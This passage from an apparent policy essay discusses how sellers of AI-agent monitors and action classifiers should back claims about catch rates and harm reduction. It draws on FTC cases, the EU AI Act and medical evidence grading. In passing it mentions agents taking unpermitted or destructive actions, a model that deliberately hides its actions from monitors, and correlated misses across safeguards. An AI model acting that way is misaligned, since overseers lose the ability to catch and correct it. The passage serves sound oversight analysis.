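A voided claim may still be true, but the seller should stop making it until it has new evidence. The seller can also make a narrower claim. For example, if its monitor has caught three real incidents but nobody has audited the rest of the activity it monitors, the seller can report the three incidents without giving a catch rate.

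A claim that a tool reduces harm needs random assignment because weaker comparisons have misled buyers. Before-and-after figures for phishing training showed reductions of up to 87%, while the largest randomised trial found a reduction of about 12%.

### Advertising law in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, already requires companies to have evidence for what they claim about AI products. Its case against Evolv Technologies closely parallels AI oversight because Evolv's scanners are meant to detect weapons and ignore harmless objects as people walk through.

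*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarised the allegations. At average sensitivity settings, the scanners failed to detect guns and knives reliably. At higher settings they detected more, but the false-alarm rate rose to as much as 50%. A seller's catch rate and false-alarm rate should come from the same test, because combining the catch rate from the high setting with the false-alarm rate from the lower one would overstate how well the scanner works at either setting.

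Evolv had also advertised a test by a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the testers to remove unfavourable findings and sponsored lunches at their conferences.

Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on them. The order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars the company from making claims about detection, false alarms or test results without "competent and reliable evidence". Qualified people must have produced and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. Evolv must have the evidence when it makes the claim and weigh it with all other relevant evidence, so it can't rely on one good test and ignore three bad ones. The order also covers claims implied by a product's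 name.

The FTC's case against Workado, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, centered on the choice of test cases. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but according to the National Law Review, independent testing found 53% on general-purpose content. The FTC alleged that the company had trained or tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing. Even if the 98% figure had been right for academic writing, somebody checking a blog post could have learned very little from it. The miss rates for Claude Code's classifier also varied with the test cases.

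The FTC is still bringing such cases. In August 2026 it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over allegations that they deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service (FTC, 2026).

American law leaves open how much evidence is enough. The Evolv order refers to the standards generally accepted in the relevant fields, and AI oversight doesn't have any yet. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects companies will have to provide information about how they trained and tested a model, but says the standards for AI performance claims are still developing (*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, 2025). The table is one suggestion for what those standards could include.

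The FTC also usually acts after customers have bought the product. Evolv had to let some schools cancel their contracts, but not schools that had first tried the scanners in a pilot of at least 30 days. The order doesn't explain this exception, but presumably a school that had tried the scanners relied less on the advertising. However, a month's pilot mostly reveals false alarms, because few people bring a weapon to school and nobody notices most of the weapons that a scanner misses. A company that tries an action classifier for a month will likewise learn how often it interrupts people, but very little about its miss rate.

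### The EU AI Act

European law requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. An ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk.

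Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and requires no test of whether the oversight works. Yan's experiment showed that people can have a button to refuse each of an agent's actions and still let through much of its overreach. Article 14's most specific rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces to a database. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, but the rule doesn't specify how many errors they have to catch.

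These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

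The harmonised standard on human oversight, which should fill in the details, was also still a draft in September 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a listing by the German standards institute DIN. Harmonised standards turn the law's requirements into technical specifications that providers can use to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the draft as not specific to any sector, and a standard that covers both hiring software and medical devices can hardly set a single miss rate for both.

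*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of ways regulators could check compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. If a checklist is enough, a company could comply by naming an overseer and installing a stop button, without measuring how many errors the overseer catches. Gaube and colleagues warn that this kind of oversight can be merely symbolic, and that the overseer may then take the blame for failures the designers or the organisation caused.

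### How medicine grades evidence

Medical researchers use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to match the wording of a claim to the strength of the evidence. Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. *Incidence and mortality of acute aflatoxicosis*, a review of a type of food poisoning, explains that evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from other studies starts at low.

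Reviewers then lower the rating if they find any of five problems. *Accuracy of epilepsy screening tools in community and primary care settings* applies them to medical screening tests, which resemble action classifiers in having both misses and false alarms:

- **Risk of bias:** the way researchers designed or ran a study distorts its result.
- **Imprecision:** small numbers leave a wide margin of error.
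- **Inconsistency:** studies of the same question disagree.
- **Indirectness:** the people, treatment, comparison or outcome in the study differ from those in the claim.
- **Publication bias:** favourable results are more likely to appear in print.

The final certainty rating determines the wording of a claim. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* gives the usual phrases. A treatment "reduces" a risk when certainty is high, "probably reduces" it when certainty is moderate, and "may reduce" it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, the treatment's effects are "very uncertain".

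Evidence about oversight tools and phishing training is often indirect, because researchers usually measure something other than the harm that matters. The San Diego trial is good evidence about clicks on test emails but weaker evidence about breaches. A reviewer might accept that training "probably reduces" clicks slightly but only that it "may reduce" breaches.

Imprecise results are also common. *Evaluation of safety of preoperative GLP-1 receptor agonists* lowered its rating of the evidence when the margin of error included both no effect and an effect large enough to matter, or when too few events had occurred. Most experiments on people who supervise AI agents would be rated one level lower for imprecision.

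GRADE also lets reviewers raise a rating, for instance when a treatment cuts a risk by more than half. If reviewers applied this rule mechanically, they would raise the ratings of some of the weakest evidence in both fields, including KnowBe4's before-and-after figures and Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. A large effect should count in a tool's favour only if the known biases are too small to explain it.

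Sellers without a trial could use the phrase "may reduce", but most readers of an advertisement would probably take it to mean "reduces". The advertisement should therefore also give the reason for the doubt, for example that customers chose whether to use the tool.

### Acting before strong evidence exists

The standard applies to what sellers claim. Buyers can reasonably use a tool before anyone has proved that it works, because waiting for a trial before protecting anybody would do harm. Similarly, medical panels that use GRADE rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation, so they can recommend a treatment on weak evidence as long as they acknowledge the weakness.

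Weak evidence is enough for a safeguard that is cheap, easy to reverse and added to existing ones. Suppose backups of an agent's files cost $1,000 a year, and each year there is a 5% chance that the agent destroys work worth $100,000. The expected loss is $5,000 a year, so the backups are worth buying if they would save the work at least one time in five. A company can test this by restoring a few files, without running a trial. Read-only access and a delay before permanent deletions are similar.

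A safeguard that seems only to add protection can make people less careful. Suppose agents attempt 100 dangerous actions and engineers catch 50. The company then adds a classifier that catches 40 of the 100, leaving 60 for the engineers.

| What the engineers do | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|
| Work without a classifier and catch half | 50 |
| Still catch half of what the classifier misses | 30 |
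| Trust the classifier and catch a tenth of what it misses | 54 |
| Still catch half, but give agents twice as much risky work | 60 |

The classifier reduces harm only if the engineers still catch more than about 17% of what it misses and don't give the agents much more risky work. A test of the classifier alone can't show whether these conditions hold. The company could check by planting tests for the engineers before and after installing the classifier, and by recording what work the agents do.

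False confidence may also have been a danger with Evolv's scanners. Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* reports that in 2022 a school's scanner missed a seven-inch knife that somebody later used in a stabbing. The incident doesn't show that the school would have been safer without the scanner. But a school that stopped searching bags because it trusted a scanner like this could end up less protected than before.

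Removing a safeguard needs stronger evidence than adding one. If a company wants to drop human review or give its agents access to live systems because it has a new monitor, it should have evidence that the new arrangement causes no more harm than the old one.

Sellers of new tools can fairly reply that nobody held the old safeguards to this standard. Approval prompts became common without a trial, and the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the plainly dangerous commands they saw. When neither option has good evidence behind it, the older one shouldn't be the default. If people barely read the prompts, it is reasonable to replace them with a classifier that did better on staged commands. The same evidence doesn't justify replacing an engineer who carefully checks every change to a live database, because the study didn't test anyone like that.

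**Tools that change quickly.** A classifier's underlying model may be replaced before a trial of it finishes. Sellers can partly address this by repeating a short test with planted actions at every release. Suppose a trial finds that a classifier reduces harm, and that version also catches 75% of planted actions. If the next version catches 150 out of 200 similar actions, its true catch rate is probably between 69% and 81%, so a large drop in the catch rate is unlikely. The seller could then keep citing the trial if it named the version tested. If the catch rate fell well below 75%, or false alarms rose sharply, the seller should stop claiming that the tool reduces harm until a new trial supports the claim. Under a comparable rule in EU law, a significant design change ends an older system's exemption.

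A short test can't detect every important change. A new model might catch as many planted actions as the old one but explain its blocks so badly that users override them. The seller could check for this by giving each major release to a random half of its customers a few weeks early. Some trial results may still apply after the tested version is replaced. For example, if people approve dangerous actions mainly because they see too many prompts, a finding that fewer prompts reduce harm could remain useful through several model updates.

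**Catastrophes too rare to count.** For the worst harms, the objection to trials is correct. Suppose a disaster occurs in one of every 10 million agent sessions, and a tool halves that rate. A trial would need about 470 million sessions in each group, with about 47 disasters in the control group, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Nobody should run that trial, so a claim that a tool reduces catastrophes can't be supported this way.

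A fall in smaller harms is weak evidence that a tool prevents a specific disaster. A tool that prevents half of accidental deletions may do nothing to stop a model that deliberately hides its actions. Sellers can stage attempts at the disaster and publish the share their tool catches, but this only shows that the tool catches staged attempts.

Companies often rely on several safeguards against the worst harms, so they also need to know whether the same cases get past all of them. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attempts, 1% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 10% do when they miss the same cases. Safeguards can miss some of the same cases, as Anthropic's testers and classifier did. A company should run its staged attempts through all its safeguards together and report how many get past every one.

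Some limits on what an agent can do need much less evidence. An agent without a password for the customer database can't delete it, and engineers can check this by trying to reach the database from the agent's account. They still have to look for other routes, such as a password in a file the agent can read. For disasters that nobody can count, limits like these are a better basis for safety than a monitor with a high catch rate.

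### Rewriting a marketing claim

An invented company advertises its action classifier like this:

> Gatepost stops 95% of dangerous AI agent actions and cuts incidents by 75%. Independently verified.

The company wrote 400 dangerous commands and 2,000 harmless ones, none of which it had used to tune the product, and paid a laboratory to run them. Gatepost blocked 380 of the dangerous commands (95%). These included 298 of the 300 attempts to send data outside the company and 82 of the 100 actions that the user had not clearly permitted. Gatepost also blocked 60 of the harmless commands.

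The 75% comes from three of the company's 40 customers. Together they recorded 12 incidents in the three months before installing Gatepost and 3 in the three months after.

The test supports a claim about staged cases, but "stops 95% of dangerous AI agent actions" suggests real ones. The company also made three quarters of the commands the easier kind. With equal numbers of each kind, the rate would have been about 91%.

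The evidence on incidents is much weaker. The three customers may have bought Gatepost because they had just had a bad few months. With 40 customers to choose from, the company could also probably have found three whose incidents fell sharply even if the product did nothing. "Independently verified" is misleading too, because the company wrote the cases and paid for the test.

The evidence supports this version:

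> In an October 2026 test, Gatepost 2.1 blocked 298 of 300 staged attempts to send data outside a company (99%) and 82 of 100 staged actions that the user had not clearly permitted (margin of error 73% to 88%). It also blocked 60 of 2,000 harmless actions (3%). We wrote the test cases and paid an outside laboratory to run them. We do not know how many dangerous actions Gatepost misses in customers' work, or whether it reduces incidents or losses.

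This version leaves out the figure for incidents because results from three selected customers can't support even the claim that Gatepost "may reduce" them. If the company published the results for all 40 customers and they showed a similar fall, it could say "may reduce" and explain that there was no control group. To claim that Gatepost reduces incidents, it would need a randomised trial, such as one that delays installation by three months for a random half of its next customers.
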